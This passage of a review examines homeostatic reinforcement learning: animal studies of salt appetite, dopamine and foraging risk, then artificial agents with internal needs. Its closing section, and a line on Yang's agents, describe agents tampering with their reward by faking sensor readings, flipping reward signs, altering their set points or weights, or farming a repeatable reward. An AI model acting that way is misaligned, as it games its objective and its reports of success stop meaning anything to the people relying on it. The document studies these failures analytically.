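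The homeostatic model can accommodate this if the animal revises its estimate of what a fluid does. Uchida, Hikida and Yamashita (2022), in *Computational Mechanisms of Osmoregulation*, use the rule

K̂ ← K̂ + α(K − K̂)

where K̂ is the estimated effect, K is the actual effect and α is the speed of learning. Suppose a flavour means nothing to a mouse at first, but each drink restores one unit of water. With α = 0.2, the estimate is 0.20 after one drink, 0.36 after two and 0.49 after three, so the mouse comes to value the flavour.

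The same rule has trouble explaining McFarland's result. If a flavour can acquire an estimate this way, so could the sight of a yellow key, and the birds with the tube should have learned to peck it. Perhaps only tastes can acquire the estimate, or perhaps the water took too long to reach the blood. The model needs a rule about which sensations an animal can connect with changes in its body, because without one it can fit learning and a failure to learn equally well.

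Uchida and colleagues applied the model to an experiment with three groups of mice that lacked sodium. One group received salt water through a tube into the stomach before the test, another had a strong salty taste during the test, and the third had neither. The salt in the stomach did not significantly change how much salt water the mice then drank, but the salty taste reduced it. This puzzled researchers because Hull's theory implies that filling the stomach should matter more.

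In the simulation, the group with the tube started halfway to its set point and still drank about as much as the group without treatment. The group with the salty taste drank less because it tasted salt whatever it did, so doing nothing seemed rewarding too. These results match the mouse experiment well, but the simulation covered only 100 choices, to represent a ten-minute test. Mice that start halfway to the set point have less sodium to make up, so in this model they should stop drinking sooner if the test lasts long enough. A longer experiment could check this.

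### Salt, need and dopamine

Sodium is useful for studying motivation because a laboratory rat normally doesn't run short of it. Rats dislike very salty water, but a rat that lacks sodium drinks it eagerly. Experimenters can cause this change overnight with drugs and then test whether the brain's response to salt changes too. They usually measure dopamine, because bursts of dopamine resemble a reward prediction error, the difference between the reward an animal receives and the reward it expected. If reward depends on need, the dopamine response to salt should also depend on whether the rat lacks sodium.

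They do. *Flexible value coding in the mesolimbic dopamine system* (Ozawa, Nakagawa and Uchida, 2025) found that activity in a major dopamine pathway in mice reflected both positive and negative values of water and salt, depending on the state of the body. *Homeostatic Reinforcement Theory Accounts for Sodium Appetitive State- and Taste-Dependent Dopamine Responding* (Duriez, Bergerot and colleagues, 2023) fitted homeostatic agents to rodents' behaviour towards salt, then compared the same agents with dopamine recordings. This is a stricter test than fitting both at once, because the agents' settings had been fitted to behaviour alone, though the recordings were not new.

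These findings support the idea that need changes reward. They are much weaker evidence for the drive function, because a simpler rule that multiplies the size of an outcome by the level of need would also make the dopamine response grow with deprivation. The way the response fades may be more informative. If drive is the square of the deficit, an animal with a deficit of five units should get steadily declining rewards of 9, 7, 5, 3 and 1 from successive one-unit portions. Bazzino, Russchen and colleagues (2026), in *Rapidly decreasing phasic dopamine responses precede a hedonic switch*, delivered salt solutions directly into rats' mouths. In the rats that reached satiation, dopamine dropped sharply rather than steadily, and appetitive behaviour dropped sharply just afterwards. A rat might detect its sodium level with a delay or only past some threshold, which would explain the sudden drop,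 but the basic model includes neither feature.

Dopamine may also reflect the value of salt without creating it. *Limbic control over the homeostatic need for sodium* (2019) reports that a lack of sodium changed how dopamine neurons in rats responded to the taste of salt. But a drug that blocks dopamine receptors in the nucleus accumbens, one of the main targets of these neurons, left the rats' appetite for salt unchanged. The switch from dislike to liking must therefore depend on something else.

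Shuvaev, Tran and colleagues (2019), in *Neural Networks with Motivation*, studied the ventral pallidum, which receives signals from the nucleus accumbens. They trained three mice to associate tones with a large or small drop of water, a large or small puff of air, or nothing. Water and air puffs came in separate blocks of trials. Among 149 neurons they found two large groups, one responding to good outcomes and the other to bad ones. They then trained an artificial network to predict the outcomes, giving it the tone and a motivation signal of +1 in water blocks and −1 in air-puff blocks. The network developed two groups of units similar to the groups of neurons in the mice.

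In this test, "motivation" only indicated which kind of block the network was in. Shuvaev and colleagues didn't vary the animals' thirst, so the recordings can't show how bodily need enters the calculation. The network did yield a testable prediction about neural wiring. Its units tended to excite others in their own group and inhibit those in the other group, which helped the network retain information about the expected outcome between the tone and the reward.

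### Incentive salience

The rival theory separates wanting something from liking it and from predicting it. As *Evolving Concepts of Emotion and Motivation* recounts, Dalbir Bindra proposed in the 1970s that a cue for a reward takes on some of the reward's power to motivate. Frederick Toates added in the 1980s that this power depends on the animal's current condition, so the smell of food attracts a hungry animal more than a full one. Incentive salience is a cue's power to motivate at a given moment.

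Zhang, Berridge and colleagues (2009), in *A Neural Computational Model of Incentive Salience*, put this into mathematics. The animal learns a value for each cue in the usual way and keeps it. When it meets the cue again, its current state changes the reward part of that value by a factor κ:

pull of the cue = r̃(r, κ) + γV(next state)

Here r is the learned reward that comes with the cue, and V is the learned value of whatever follows. The multiplicative version of r̃ is κr, so a change of state strengthens or weakens a reward. The additive version is r + log κ, which can also turn a bad outcome into a good one. If the animal's state is the same as during training, κ is 1 and both versions reduce to ordinary learned value. Each appetite has its own κ, so a lack of salt affects cues for salt but not cues for sugar.

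The formula implies that, in a chain of cues, raising κ strengthens only the pull of the cue that comes with the reward. Suppose one tone leads to a second tone, which comes with sugar worth 1, and γ is 0.9. Normally the pulls are 0.9 and 1. If a drug raises κ to 2, the pull of the second tone doubles to 2, but the first stays at 0.9 because no sugar comes with it. Zhang and colleagues compared this with recordings from the ventral pallidum of rats that had received amphetamine, and the drug selectively strengthened the response to the second cue. The recordings came from an earlier study, so this was again a fit to existing data.

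Taken literally, the same feature conflicts with a result from Mollenauer. Rats that had learned to run down an alley for food while hungry slowed down as soon as they were tested full. The multiplicative version leaves the value of being at the start of the alley unchanged, because there is no food there yet. Zhang and colleagues intended their model only for the pull of cues, not for all goal-directed action, so the result is weaker evidence against it, but the model also explains less behavior.

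### The salt experiment

*Instant Transformation of Learned Repulsion into Motivational "Wanting"* (Robinson and Berridge, 2013) reports a better test. Robinson and Berridge trained 12 rats with three levers that slid into the cage, each with its own sound. After one lever appeared, a tube squirted a solution about three times as salty as seawater into the rat's mouth. Another lever came before a squirt of sugar water, and the third predicted nothing. The rats got the squirts whatever they did. They soon approached and nibbled the sugar lever, but they turned away from the salt lever, sometimes pressing against the opposite wall.

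After at least 50 pairings, Robinson and Berridge gave the rats drugs that mimic a lack of sodium. The next day they presented the levers without any squirts, so that the rats couldn't discover that salt now tasted good. The rats approached the salt lever the first time it appeared, and sniffed and nibbled it. They pressed it over ten times as much as on any earlier day, while their behaviour towards the other two levers didn't change. If the rats had stored only the salt lever's past value, they should have kept away from it until they had tasted salt again.

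Later that day the rats tasted the strong salt solution and showed signs of liking it, such as licking their lips and paws. This experience did not make the lever more attractive. Once the rats' sodium level had returned to normal, the lever lost much of its attraction, even though they hadn't tasted the solution since the day of the test.

The published model of incentive salience had already predicted an immediate change, so the experiment was a real test of it. The result was not a complete surprise, because earlier experiments had shown that rats short of sodium seek out a bitter or sour flavour they once tasted together with salt. Robinson and Berridge's contribution was to show that a bodily need can turn strong, learned repulsion into attraction towards an object that has never benefited the animal.

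### Which models explain it?

A habit learner fails, because it has stored a negative value for the lever and has no reason to change it. Adding sodium level to the state doesn't help by itself, because the rats had never been short of sodium and so had learned nothing about that condition. Keramati and Gutkin's rule for habits, which multiplies stored values by the ratio of new drive to old drive, makes things worse. A positive multiplier can't turn a negative value positive, so the rats should have fled from the lever faster. (If their sodium had been exactly at its set point in training, the old drive would be zero and the rule would have no answer at all.)

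The multiplicative version of incentive salience fails for the same reason. If the lever's learned value is −1.3 and κ rises to 5, the new value is −6.5. The additive version gives −1.3 + ln 5, or about 0.3, which has the right sign. But Dayan and Berridge (2014) acknowledge in *Model-based and model-free Pavlovian reward learning* that the formula describes the change without explaining how the brain computes it. To apply the salt factor to only one lever, the rat must remember which lever went with salt, and a stored value of −1.3 doesn't contain that information.

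Dayan and Berridge conclude that the rats used a simple internal model. In this model, the lever reminds the rat of the taste of salt but not of how unpleasant it was, and the state of the rat's body then determines how valuable that taste is. This need not require much reasoning, since rats without a cerebral cortex can still adjust to a new need for salt in this way.

A homeostatic agent that predicts outcomes fits this description closely. It learns that the lever signals salt and computes the reward from its drive function. With a squared drive and one unit of salt, the lever predicts a reward of −1 at the set point and 3 at a deficit of two units, so the sign changes without a special factor. The agent must already have a drive function that covers a condition it has never been in, which is plausible if evolution supplied it.

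This explanation may be too strong, because it implies that an agent that knows what salt would do for it should also be willing to work for salt immediately. In some experiments, rats newly short of sodium did not favour actions that had earned them salt until they had tasted salt in that state. In others, they pressed a lever associated with salt. Dayan and Berridge discuss the possibility that animals use different systems to judge cues and actions. Another suggestion is that a rat in an unfamiliar state is unsure of its predictions and falls back on habit. The homeostatic model includes neither separate systems nor this uncertainty, so it doesn't predict when rats will fail to work for salt.

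Dopamine recordings complicate both theories. Cone, Fortin and colleagues (2016) found that the dopamine response to the taste of salt changed with rats' sodium level, even in rats that had never needed salt before. But the response to a cue for salt developed only after long experience of salt as something pleasant. If the response to the lever develops the same way, a burst of dopamine can't be what first drew Robinson and Berridge's rats to it. Robinson and Berridge did find raised activity in dopamine-related areas, but they used a marker of general neural activity and didn't measure dopamine itself.

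### Anticipation and the strength of salt

Keramati and Gutkin argue that incentive salience can't explain why animals warmed up before alcohol cooled them. The animals' temperature was still normal at the time of the cue, so κ, the factor for bodily state, was at its reference value of 1 and gave them no reason to act. This is right about the factor, but when κ is 1, Zhang and colleagues' model becomes an ordinary learning model, which could learn to warm up if being cold counts as a punishment. Unlike the drive function, however, it doesn't explain why cold should be punishing or why warming is punishing on a hot day.

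Experiments with several salt concentrations could distinguish the theories more directly. Suppose a squirt contains 1, 2 or 3 units of sodium, and a rat with normal sodium levels assigns these amounts values of −1, −4 and −9. A simple example in Shuvaev and colleagues' paper represents a lack of sodium by reversing the sign of the reward. The additive model instead adds the same amount, here 10, to each value. The last row uses a squared drive and a deficit of two units.

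| Model | 1 unit | 2 units | 3 units | Best strength |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal sodium | −1 | −4 | −9 | Weakest |
| Sign reversal | 1 | 4 | 9 | Strongest |
| Additive shift | 9 | 6 | 1 | Weakest |
| Drive reduction | 3 | 4 | 3 | Middle |

Zhang and colleagues prefer the additive version partly because it keeps the order of preference the same whatever the deficit. Under drive reduction, the best strength depends on the deficit, and the strongest squirt would be best at a deficit of five units. Experimenters would therefore need to test rats at more than one level of depletion, before the rats can learn from the new taste.

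### Taking risks when food is short

The homeostatic model predicts that an animal below its set point will avoid risk, but behavioural ecologists have long argued that such an animal should sometimes seek it. Under their energy-budget rule, a forager should avoid risk if its average intake will keep it alive, and seek risk if it won't. For example, a small bird that can't expect to find enough food before a cold night is more likely to survive if it chooses a food source with a more variable yield.

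A bird with one choice left before dark can take three seeds for certain or an even chance of six or none. The table compares the bird's chance of surviving with its expected reward under a squared drive, where the deficit is the number of seeds it needs.

| Seeds needed | Survival, certain option | Survival, gamble | Reward, certain option | Reward, gamble |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 100% | 50% | 3 | −6 |
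| 4 | 0% | 50% | 15 | 6 |

Both approaches favour the certain option when the bird needs two seeds, but if it needs four, a bird that follows the homeostatic reward takes three and dies. Keramati and Gutkin's simulation of risk doesn't cover this case. They set average energy intake equal to normal expenditure, so their agents stayed close to the set point and never faced starvation.

Early experiments supported the ecologists. Caraco, Martindale and Whittam (1980), in *An Empirical Demonstration of Risk-Sensitive Foraging Preferences*, let yellow-eyed juncos, which are small songbirds, choose between a fixed number of seeds and a variable number with the same average. Birds getting enough food to meet their needs preferred the fixed number, while those getting too little preferred the variable one. In a 1990 experiment, Caraco and colleagues changed the temperature instead. The juncos favoured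 the fixed option at 19°C and the variable one at 1°C, when they needed more energy to keep warm.

The pattern has not held up well across species. *Risky Theories* (Kacelnik and Bateson, 1996), a review of the field, found that animals usually avoid variation in the amount of food or are indifferent to it, but strongly prefer variation in how long they have to wait. In *Triumphs and Trials of the Risk Paradigm*, Kacelnik and El Mouden (2013) judged the evidence that animals switch preferences with their energy budget to be weak. Many of the animals in these studies were much larger than juncos and could survive a day with little food, so they may never have been in the situation the rule describes.

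The homeostatic model fits the more common pattern. Because its drive is curved, animals should avoid variable amounts, and because it discounts future rewards, they should prefer variable delays. At γ = 0.9, a reward of 1 after five steps is worth 0.59, while an even chance of getting it at once or after ten steps is worth 0.67. Any learner that discounts this way would also prefer variable delays. The juncos' choices still conflict with the model under its usual exponents, but not with drive reduction in general. If drive levels off once a deficit is almost certainly fatal, as it would if drive measured the chance of dying, the same model would produce gambling when starvation is near. For a fair test, researchers would have to fix the shape of the drive curve before looking at the animals' choices.

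There is much less evidence about people. Yoshida and colleagues describe the homeostatic reward as compatible with prospect theory, Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky's account of how people choose under risk, but the two agree only partly. With a squared drive and a deficit of two units, gaining a unit gives a reward of 3 and losing one gives −5, so losses weigh more than gains, as they do for people. However, prospect theory also holds that people tend to gamble when they face a loss, and the homeostatic agent doesn't. It chooses a certain loss of one unit, with a reward of −5, over an even chance of losing two units or nothing, which has an average reward of −6.

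### Working backwards from behaviour

In all these experiments, researchers start with a known need and look for its effect on behaviour. They can also use inverse reinforcement learning to infer an animal's rewards from its behaviour. Early methods assumed that rewards never change, so they could not account for the effect of hunger on them.

In *Dynamic Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Characterizing Animal Behavior*, Ashwood, Jha and Pillow (2022) allowed an animal's reward to change over time. Their method represents the reward as a weighted mixture of maps, each showing how attractive every location is for one goal. The maps stay fixed while their weights change. They applied the method to two groups of mice exploring a labyrinth and recovered rewards that a person could interpret. In *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Switching Rewards and History Dependency for Characterizing Animal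 Behaviors*, Ke, Wu and colleagues (2025) modelled an animal as switching between hidden states, each with its own reward function. Both the rewards and the switches can depend on where the animal has recently been. This model described real animal behaviour better than models without that history.

A better description of behaviour doesn't establish that the hidden states are needs, because different combinations of state and reward can produce identical behaviour. Suppose a mouse can go for water or explore, and how often it does each depends on the difference between their values. At first water is worth 2 and exploring is worth 1, so under a common choice rule the mouse goes for water 73% of the time. An hour later it does so only 50% of the time. The value of water may have fallen to 1 because the mouse is less thirsty, or the value of exploring may have risen to 2 because it is bored.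 Its recorded choices would look the same in both cases. They would also be unchanged if every value were twice as large and the mouse chose twice as erratically.

Ng and colleagues' shaping theorem implies that a reward for reducing drive leads to the same best behaviour as a small penalty for any drive that remains. So once an animal has learned its task perfectly, even an experimenter who knows its internal state can't tell from its choices whether it enjoys relief or only dislikes being in need, although its behaviour while learning might reveal this.

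Interventions can settle some of these questions. If the experimenter puts water into the mouse's stomach, a mouse that was losing its thirst should visit the water less, while one that was growing bored should behave as before. Robinson and Berridge's experiment is so informative because they changed one bodily need, left the levers and the rats' training alone, and looked at the first response.

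### Predictions that still need a test

Keramati and Gutkin listed several predictions in 2014 that set their theory apart from others. Yoshida and colleagues' 2025 review, which is sympathetic to the theory, cites no direct test of these:

- The value of a portion should rise with its size and then fall, instead of rising steadily as it would if reward were simply deprivation times size.
- An animal should choose to have an outcome that reduces a deviation before one that increases it.
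- An animal should be able to learn a new action, such as pressing a lever for warmth, when a cue warns it of cold. Some theories of predictive regulation allow only reflexes such as shivering.
- In McFarland's task, birds should reach satiation faster when more of the water goes through the mouth, because they will peck faster.
- If a lever that delivers 1 gram of food suddenly delivers an eighth of a gram, the animal should press in a short burst before settling at a new, higher rate. It waits as long as usual, finds that one press no longer makes up the deficit, and has to catch up. In older models of regulation, which act only when the internal state falls below a threshold, the rate changes without a burst.

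The prediction about portion size would be the most useful to test because it depends directly on the idea of a set point, but it is easy to test badly. An animal given a large meal can stop eating when it has had enough, so a large portion may never take it past its set point. Squirting fixed amounts into the mouth, as Bazzino and colleagues did with salt, would solve this problem. The animal also has to know how big the portion is before it can judge its worth, and training each animal with a separate cue for each amount would teach it this.

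## Do artificial agents perform better with internal states?

A model can be useful for building machines even if it describes animals badly. An engineer wants to know whether an agent with an internal state does better than a similar agent without one, and a fair comparison gives both agents the same information. The hungry-or-sated animal, for example, earned nearly four times as much reward when it could see its hunger, purely because of the extra information. Yoshida (2025) describes a subtler information advantage. A homeostatic agent's reward depends on how its body changes, so an agent that senses its body and has a memory can work out what reward it has just received. This may be enough for it to learn to adapt when rewards change, so the agent it is compared with should also get its latest reward as an input.

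The experiment should also measure success by something neither agent can redefine, such as survival time. Yang's agents could raise their own weighted reward in VizDoom by changing the weights. The experiment should also include an agent that has the internal state but uses it wrongly. Without one, an apparent benefit of tracking needs could come from something incidental, such as a larger network or more varied behaviour.

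### Rewards for food and rewards for balance

The simplest alternative to a homeostatic reward is a fixed reward for catching food. According to Laurencon and colleagues, Naoto Yoshida's group tried this and found, unsurprisingly, that it didn't lead to homeostatic behaviour. A fixed reward of 1 for every step the agent stays alive would be a tougher comparison. In several of these simulations, an episode ends when the body strays too far from its set point, so this reward would also encourage the agent to regulate its body, without requiring a drive function.

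Homeostatic rewards can produce complicated movement. Yoshida et al. trained agents with low-level control of their movements, and adaptive behaviour emerged from the homeostatic objective. Yoshida and colleagues report that agents in a 2024 simulation had to move to get food, so they learned to move their whole bodies as a side effect of regulating their internal states. Laurencon and colleagues describe the total reward in this line of work as the homeostatic reward plus a cost based on the agent's sense of its own body position and movement. Neither part rewards walking or foraging as such, so a designer doesn't have to write a separate reward for each skill. Whether agents learn to walk faster or better this way than with a reward for walking is a separate question.

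Robots are an obvious application. Laurencon and colleagues trace the idea to W. Grey Walter's early robots, which had to find a recharging station when their batteries ran low. *Modeling long-term nutritional behaviors using deep homeostatic reinforcement learning* gives the example of a household robot that has to charge itself, control its temperature, do housework and replace its parts, all with one body. Yoshida's group also addressed robot behaviour in a 2024 follow-up to the movement simulations.

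In 2013, Cos, Cañamero and colleagues, in *Hedonic Value*, studied how the internal processing of reward affects an agent's stability. Their agent has three drives: hunger, fatigue and curiosity. It wanders until it meets an object and then chooses to eat it, shelter in it or interact with it. They ran 20 simulations in each of three worlds:

| World | What an object allows | Actions needed to satisfy all drives |
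|---|---|---|
| Ideal | All three behaviours | 11 |
| Abundant | Interaction, plus either food or shelter | 18 |
| Scarce | Only one behaviour | 26 |

The agent learned different strategies in different worlds. Its preferred action matched its most urgent drive 72% of the time in the ideal world and about 65% in the abundant one. In the scarce world it mostly did whatever the nearest object allowed, which makes sense if the next object may be far away. Its average remaining drive was low in both the abundant world (about 0.05) and the scarce one (about 0.035).

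Cos and colleagues conclude that the way an agent processes reward strongly influences its stability, but they varied the world and used the same reward formula throughout. They argue against a fixed reward with the example of a compulsive glutton who eats far past fullness, but they didn't run a fixed-reward agent for comparison. Their formula also conflicts with the paper's starting observation that food gives less pleasure as an eater fills up. It divides the improvement by the deviation that remains, so reducing a single deficit from 0.9 to 0.8 earns a reward of 0.125, while reducing it from 0.2 to 0.1 earns 1.

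### One learner or one per need?

A homeostatic agent usually combines all its needs into one drive and learns from one reward. *Modularity benefits reinforcement learning agents with competing homeostatic drives* (Dulberg, Dubey and colleagues, 2022) compares such an agent with one that has a separate learner for each need. Both agents move around a grid with four resources, each concentrated in a different place and each raising one of four internal variables. All four start at 0.5, have a set point of 5 and fall by 0.004 per step. The agents see the nearby squares and all four variables, and learn over a single lifetime of 30,000 steps.

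The single learner is a deep Q-network whose reward is the fall in total drive. The modular agent has four smaller networks, each rewarded for the fall in the drive for its own need. It adds up the four Q-values for each action and takes the action with the highest total. The two agents have the same number of adjustable parameters, about 1.09 million. Dulberg and colleagues chose the discount factor that worked best for the single learner, 0.5, and scored both agents by their average distance from the set points over the second half of life. The comparison is careful in its inputs, network size and scoring.

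The agents differed mainly in how much random exploration they needed. The single learner did better when it began with a long period of mostly random actions. With almost no random actions, the modular agent did as well as the best single learners. Dulberg and colleagues suggest that pursuing one need, such as water, takes the agent to new places and so provides exploration for the modules that handle its other needs.

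Dulberg and colleagues also fixed the fourth variable at 20 halfway through the agents' lives, far above anything the agents had experienced. The modular agent kept the other three variables steady, while the single learner's drifted and did not clearly recover. The drive function could explain much of this difference. With the exponents used in the study, the single learner's drive is the square root of the sum of the fourth powers of the deviations. If all four deviations are 1, correcting one of them gives a reward of √4 − √3 ≈ 0.27. If the fourth deviation is stuck at 15, the same correction gives only about 0.002, because the stuck variable dominates the sum. A module in the modular agent receives 1 in both cases. The single learner therefore lost nearly all its reward for correcting the other three variables. Testing a single learner whose reward is the sum of the four modules' rewards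 would show how much of the benefit comes from having separate learners.

Adding up Q-values can also lead an agent to choose the worse path, because each module learns the value of an action as if it will control every later choice. Suppose one path leads to a place where the agent can take either 10 units of food or 10 of water, and another leads to 6 units of both. The food module values the paths at 10 and 6, and so does the water module, so the totals are 20 and 12. The agent takes the first path and gets 10 units, although the second would have given it 12. This experiment was unlikely to reveal the problem, because a discount factor of 0.5 gives little weight to later rewards.

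The modules could instead learn the value of what the agent actually does, but *Composing the value signal for dopamine-mediated learning* (2025) points out that an agent's behaviour can change drastically when its needs shift, which makes values learned from that behaviour unreliable. A longer study from 2023, *Having multiple selves helps learning agents explore and adapt*, compared the two designs in a variety of environments and found that modular agents satisfied their overall needs much better.

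### Attending to the most urgent need

Agents in most of these simulations sense all their needs perfectly. In *Interoceptive Attention as Dynamic Homeostatic Prioritization in a Foraging Agent*, Grimbly, Kuske and colleagues (2026) gave agents a limited capacity to sense their own bodies and asked where they should direct it. The agents live on a 6-by-6 grid with two food tiles and two water tiles. Their food and water reserves start full at 5 and fall by one per step, and an agent dies if either reaches zero. A third reserve, air, runs down on water tiles and recovers elsewhere, but running out isn't fatal. A fourth internal signal is a dummy that never changes.

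Each channel reports the true level with probability κ and otherwise gives one of the five wrong levels at random. The four values of κ can add up to at most 2.6. The uniform agent has κ = 0.65 on every channel. The attentive agent has κ = 0.9 on the need it currently believes is most urgent and 0.567 on each of the others. Both agents use active inference to plan three steps ahead and have 100 trials to learn each grid layout. A trial is a success if the agent survives 60 steps.

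Over 11 layouts, with 32 runs of each agent on each layout, the attentive agent's survival rate was 0.414 and the uniform agent's was 0.199. A planner that knew the environment exactly reached about 0.66. (Grimbly and colleagues also give averages that include a twelfth layout. The two sets of averages can't both be right, because together they imply a negative survival rate for the uniform agent on that layout, but the gap is 20 to 22 percentage points in both.)

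The size of the benefit depends on the layout. On the five easiest layouts in the main comparison, the rates were 0.696 and about 0.41. The uniform agent never survived on layouts of medium difficulty, which raises the overall ratio. No agent survived on the hardest layouts, because the farther resource is six steps from the start and an agent with five units of food and water loses one of each per step. These layouts therefore don't test attention.

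Grimbly and colleagues included a control that most of these studies lack: an agent that gives the high precision to its least urgent need. It survived less often than the uniform agent (95% confidence interval 0.108 to 0.181), so uneven attention does not help in itself. But the dummy channel always has a need of zero, so under the published rule it will usually count as the least urgent. The control agent would then have given most of its extra precision to a signal that carries no information, and sensed all its real needs less accurately than the uniform agent did. A better control would attend to the least urgent of the three real needs.

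In a more informative control, the agent always attended to hunger. On easy layouts, it did as well as the attentive agent, and both survived 83% of the time. The benefit there came from a good fixed setting, which a designer could have entered by hand. When Grimbly and colleagues alternated whether hunger or thirst was more pressing, the attentive agent did better by 23.5 percentage points. An internal state that tracks need is useful when the most urgent need keeps changing.

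Attention could help by giving the agent a better idea of its condition or by changing how it plans. The planner scores a plan by how well the sensor readings it expects match those of a full body. Take two possible levels of a need, and let g be the difference in the log preference for reading one rather than the other. A reading is correct with probability κ, and each wrong reading has probability (1 − κ)/5, so the difference in the plan's score is

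[κ − (1 − κ)/5] · g

The bracketed expression equals 0.88 when κ = 0.9 and 0.48 when κ = 0.567. The most urgent need therefore counts nearly twice as much in planning as each of the others, even if the agent learns nothing new about its body. In this model κ acts as a needs weight, but unlike the weights in Yang's model, it follows a rule based on need.

The experiments fit this explanation. When the planner used the uniform κ but the agent's senses stayed attentive, survival dropped by 20 points, about half the benefit. When only the planner used the attentive κ, survival on the five easy layouts was 0.865, no worse than when the senses used it too. Much of the gain may therefore come from reweighting needs, which an agent could do without any limit on its senses. Grimbly and colleagues propose testing an agent that changes only how much it prefers to satisfy each need.

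The benefit also shrinks when the outside world is unreliable. In another test, food could turn to poison as the agent stepped onto it. At the lowest risk, 2% per step, the attentive agent survived 56% of the time and the uniform agent 22%. At 10%, their survival rates were 8% and 4%.

### Seeing a partner's need and sharing it

An agent's internal state can include another agent's needs. *Homeostatic Coupling for Prosocial Behavior*, by Naoto Yoshida and Kingson Man, distinguishes between letting an agent observe its partner's state and making the agent's own drive depend on that state. In the simplest experiment, one agent has food and the other has none. At each step, the agent with food either eats or passes food to its partner. Each agent's energy is either high or low, and high energy has a 10% chance of dropping at each step. The episode ends if either agent's energy stays low for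 ten steps in a row.

When the agents' needs are coupled, the first agent's drive is

D = D(own) + 0.5 · D(partner)

Each agent's drive is about 0.05 when its energy is high and 3.00 when it is low. Feeding a partner with low energy lowers the first agent's total drive by about 1.47. If the first agent passes up a meal, there is a 10% risk that its own energy will drop, which raises its drive by about 0.29 on average, so feeding the partner is worthwhile. The coupling changes only the reward, so the first agent's own energy doesn't fall when its partner goes hungry.

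Yoshida and Man trained 20 agents in each of four conditions, with and without sight of the partner's state and with and without coupling. Agents that could see their partner's state but weren't coupled to it rarely fed the partner, and their episodes were as short as those of agents with neither sight nor coupling. Coupled agents kept themselves and their partners alive. Those that couldn't see the partner's energy did so by passing food very often, while those that could see it passed food mainly when the partner needed it. The same differences appeared in a corridor where the agent had to carry food to its partner and in an open field where both agents could move.

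In the experiment, seeing the partner's need had little effect on agents that had no stake in it, but this result depends on the reward. An agent that is fed and at its set point can expect no further reward from drive reduction, so it loses nothing when its partner's death ends the episode. Suppose it instead earned a reward of 1 for every step. An unfed partner would last about 20 steps. With the discount factor of 0.99 that Yoshida and Man used, an episode of that length would be worth about 18, and one that never ended would be worth 100. A selfish agent would then have good reason to feed its partner, and seeing the partner's energy would help it do so. The experiment shows that coupling is needed when agents don't depend on each other, or when their reward doesn't reflect that they do.

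Real animals can't read each other's energy levels directly, so in another experiment the agents had to infer them. The same rule converted each agent's energy level into an outward expression, a list of five numbers. The agent with food learned to decode its own expressions, using its own energy level as the correct answer, and then applied the decoder to its partner's. The table shows the average number of steps both agents survived in the corridor.

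| First agent | Trained decoder | Untrained decoder |
|---|---|---|
| Infers the partner's state only | 342 | 295 |
| Coupled only | 2,147 | 1,628 |
| Both | 2,812 | 1,182 |

A partner that starts at its set point and never eats lasts 333 steps in this environment, so the agents in the first row evidently did almost nothing to help it. Coupling worked surprisingly well with a random, untrained decoder, and Yoshida and Man have no firm explanation for this. Perhaps even a random decoder's output changes as the partner's energy changes, so the agent still has a reason to influence it.

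### Tasks that aren't about needs

In all these experiments, the agent's task is entirely or mostly to meet its own needs. The results support using internal states in machines that have to keep several quantities in balance, but they are weaker evidence for machines that also have another job to do, such as delivery drones.

In *Human-Inspired Pavlovian and Instrumental Learning for Autonomous Agents Navigation*, Shan, Guidi and colleagues (2026) come closer to this case by simulating several agents that search for a hidden target among obstacles without GPS. As an agent's battery and remaining mission time leave their normal range, a growing penalty in its reward steers it towards more efficient routes. The system learned faster and more safely than standard learners, but it also combines a module that learns from radio signals, a habit learner, a planner and a rule for choosing between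 the habit learner and the planner. Shan and colleagues attribute the safer exploration to the radio-signal module, so these gains are not evidence for the battery signal. To isolate its effect, one could compare agents that all observe their battery level but differ in whether it changes their reward.

Candia-Rivera (2026), in *Interoceptive machine framework*, a review of this field, gives a general formula for combining a task with bodily needs:

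reward = task reward − λ · (cost of deviations from the healthy range)

Candia-Rivera suggests that this may prevent success at the task from making up for severe internal instability, but it doesn't if λ is fixed. If a robot loses 5 points of reward for overheating and gains 6 for finishing a job early, it will overheat to finish early. A designer who wants to rule this out needs a firm limit that no task reward can override. The formula also implies that attending to its needs can make an agent worse at its task, at least in the short run, because it gives up task reward to protect itself. It should gain overall only if breakdowns would have lost it more task reward, and many software tasks have nothing comparable to a breakdown.

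Outside survival tasks, the evidence is stronger for internal states that hold knowledge than for states like hunger. Agents in mazes explored more when they could see their own visit counts, and in Atari games, learned intrinsic rewards improved scores.

Language models raise a further problem because they can write convincingly about needs they don't have. A model can therefore do well on *MotiveBench* or *MultivationBench* without having any needs. The agents in *Simulating Generative Social Agents* do have needs, but they are meant to simulate people, so they succeed if they produce a realistic day, whether or not their needs help them get anything done.

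Candia-Rivera distinguishes internal variables that steer an agent's behaviour from passive telemetry, which a system records but doesn't act on. Two of the review's requirements for a genuine case are that the agent keeps the variables within bounds despite disturbances and that it changes its subgoals when they deviate. Changing an energy reading in a language-model agent's prompt isn't a sufficient test, since almost any change to a prompt can change the output. An experimenter could instead show one agent its true energy level over a long task and show another a plausible but false reading. If the true reading helps the agent manage its energy, the first agent should run out less often, and if the need for energy helps with the task, that agent should also get more of the task done.

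## What goes wrong when an agent can change its own internal state?

An agent whose reward depends on its internal state can earn reward by changing that state directly. Suppose an animal has a food deficit of 2 and its drive is the square of the deficit. Eating two units of food earns a reward of 4. The animal would also earn 4 if it could make its energy gauge read two units too high or lower its set point by two units, but it would still be short of food.

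Animals normally have little control over the internal signals that track their needs, but an experimenter can give it to them. In a 1954 experiment by James Olds and Peter Milner, rats could press a button that stimulated a reward area in their brains, and they pressed it so persistently that they neglected food and sleep. An artificial agent's needs are numbers in a computer, so a capable agent may find its own way to change them.

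### Tampering and gaming

*Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2019) uses the term reward tampering for an agent's inappropriate influence on the process that produces its reward. An agent can tamper with the reward function, the rule that turns information into reward, as the animal that lowers its set point does. It can also tamper with the information that goes into the function, like the animal that fakes its gauge.

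Gaming is different because the agent exploits a badly chosen rule without changing the reward process. For example, an agent that earns a reward whenever it picks up a key might keep dropping the same key and picking it up again. Gaming a repeatable cycle like this is called farming.

Everitt and colleagues illustrate tampering with a grid in which an agent should push diamonds, not rocks, into a goal area. In one version, the program mistakenly rewards rocks and penalises diamonds. Stepping on certain tiles flips the sign of one reward or the other, and visiting the user corrects both. An agent that maximises the reward it receives makes both rewards positive and collects both rocks and diamonds. In another version, the agent can see only four tiles at a time, and it can in effect tape pictures of diamonds to its camera lens. It earns the most by filling its view with fake diamonds and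 walking to the goal area.

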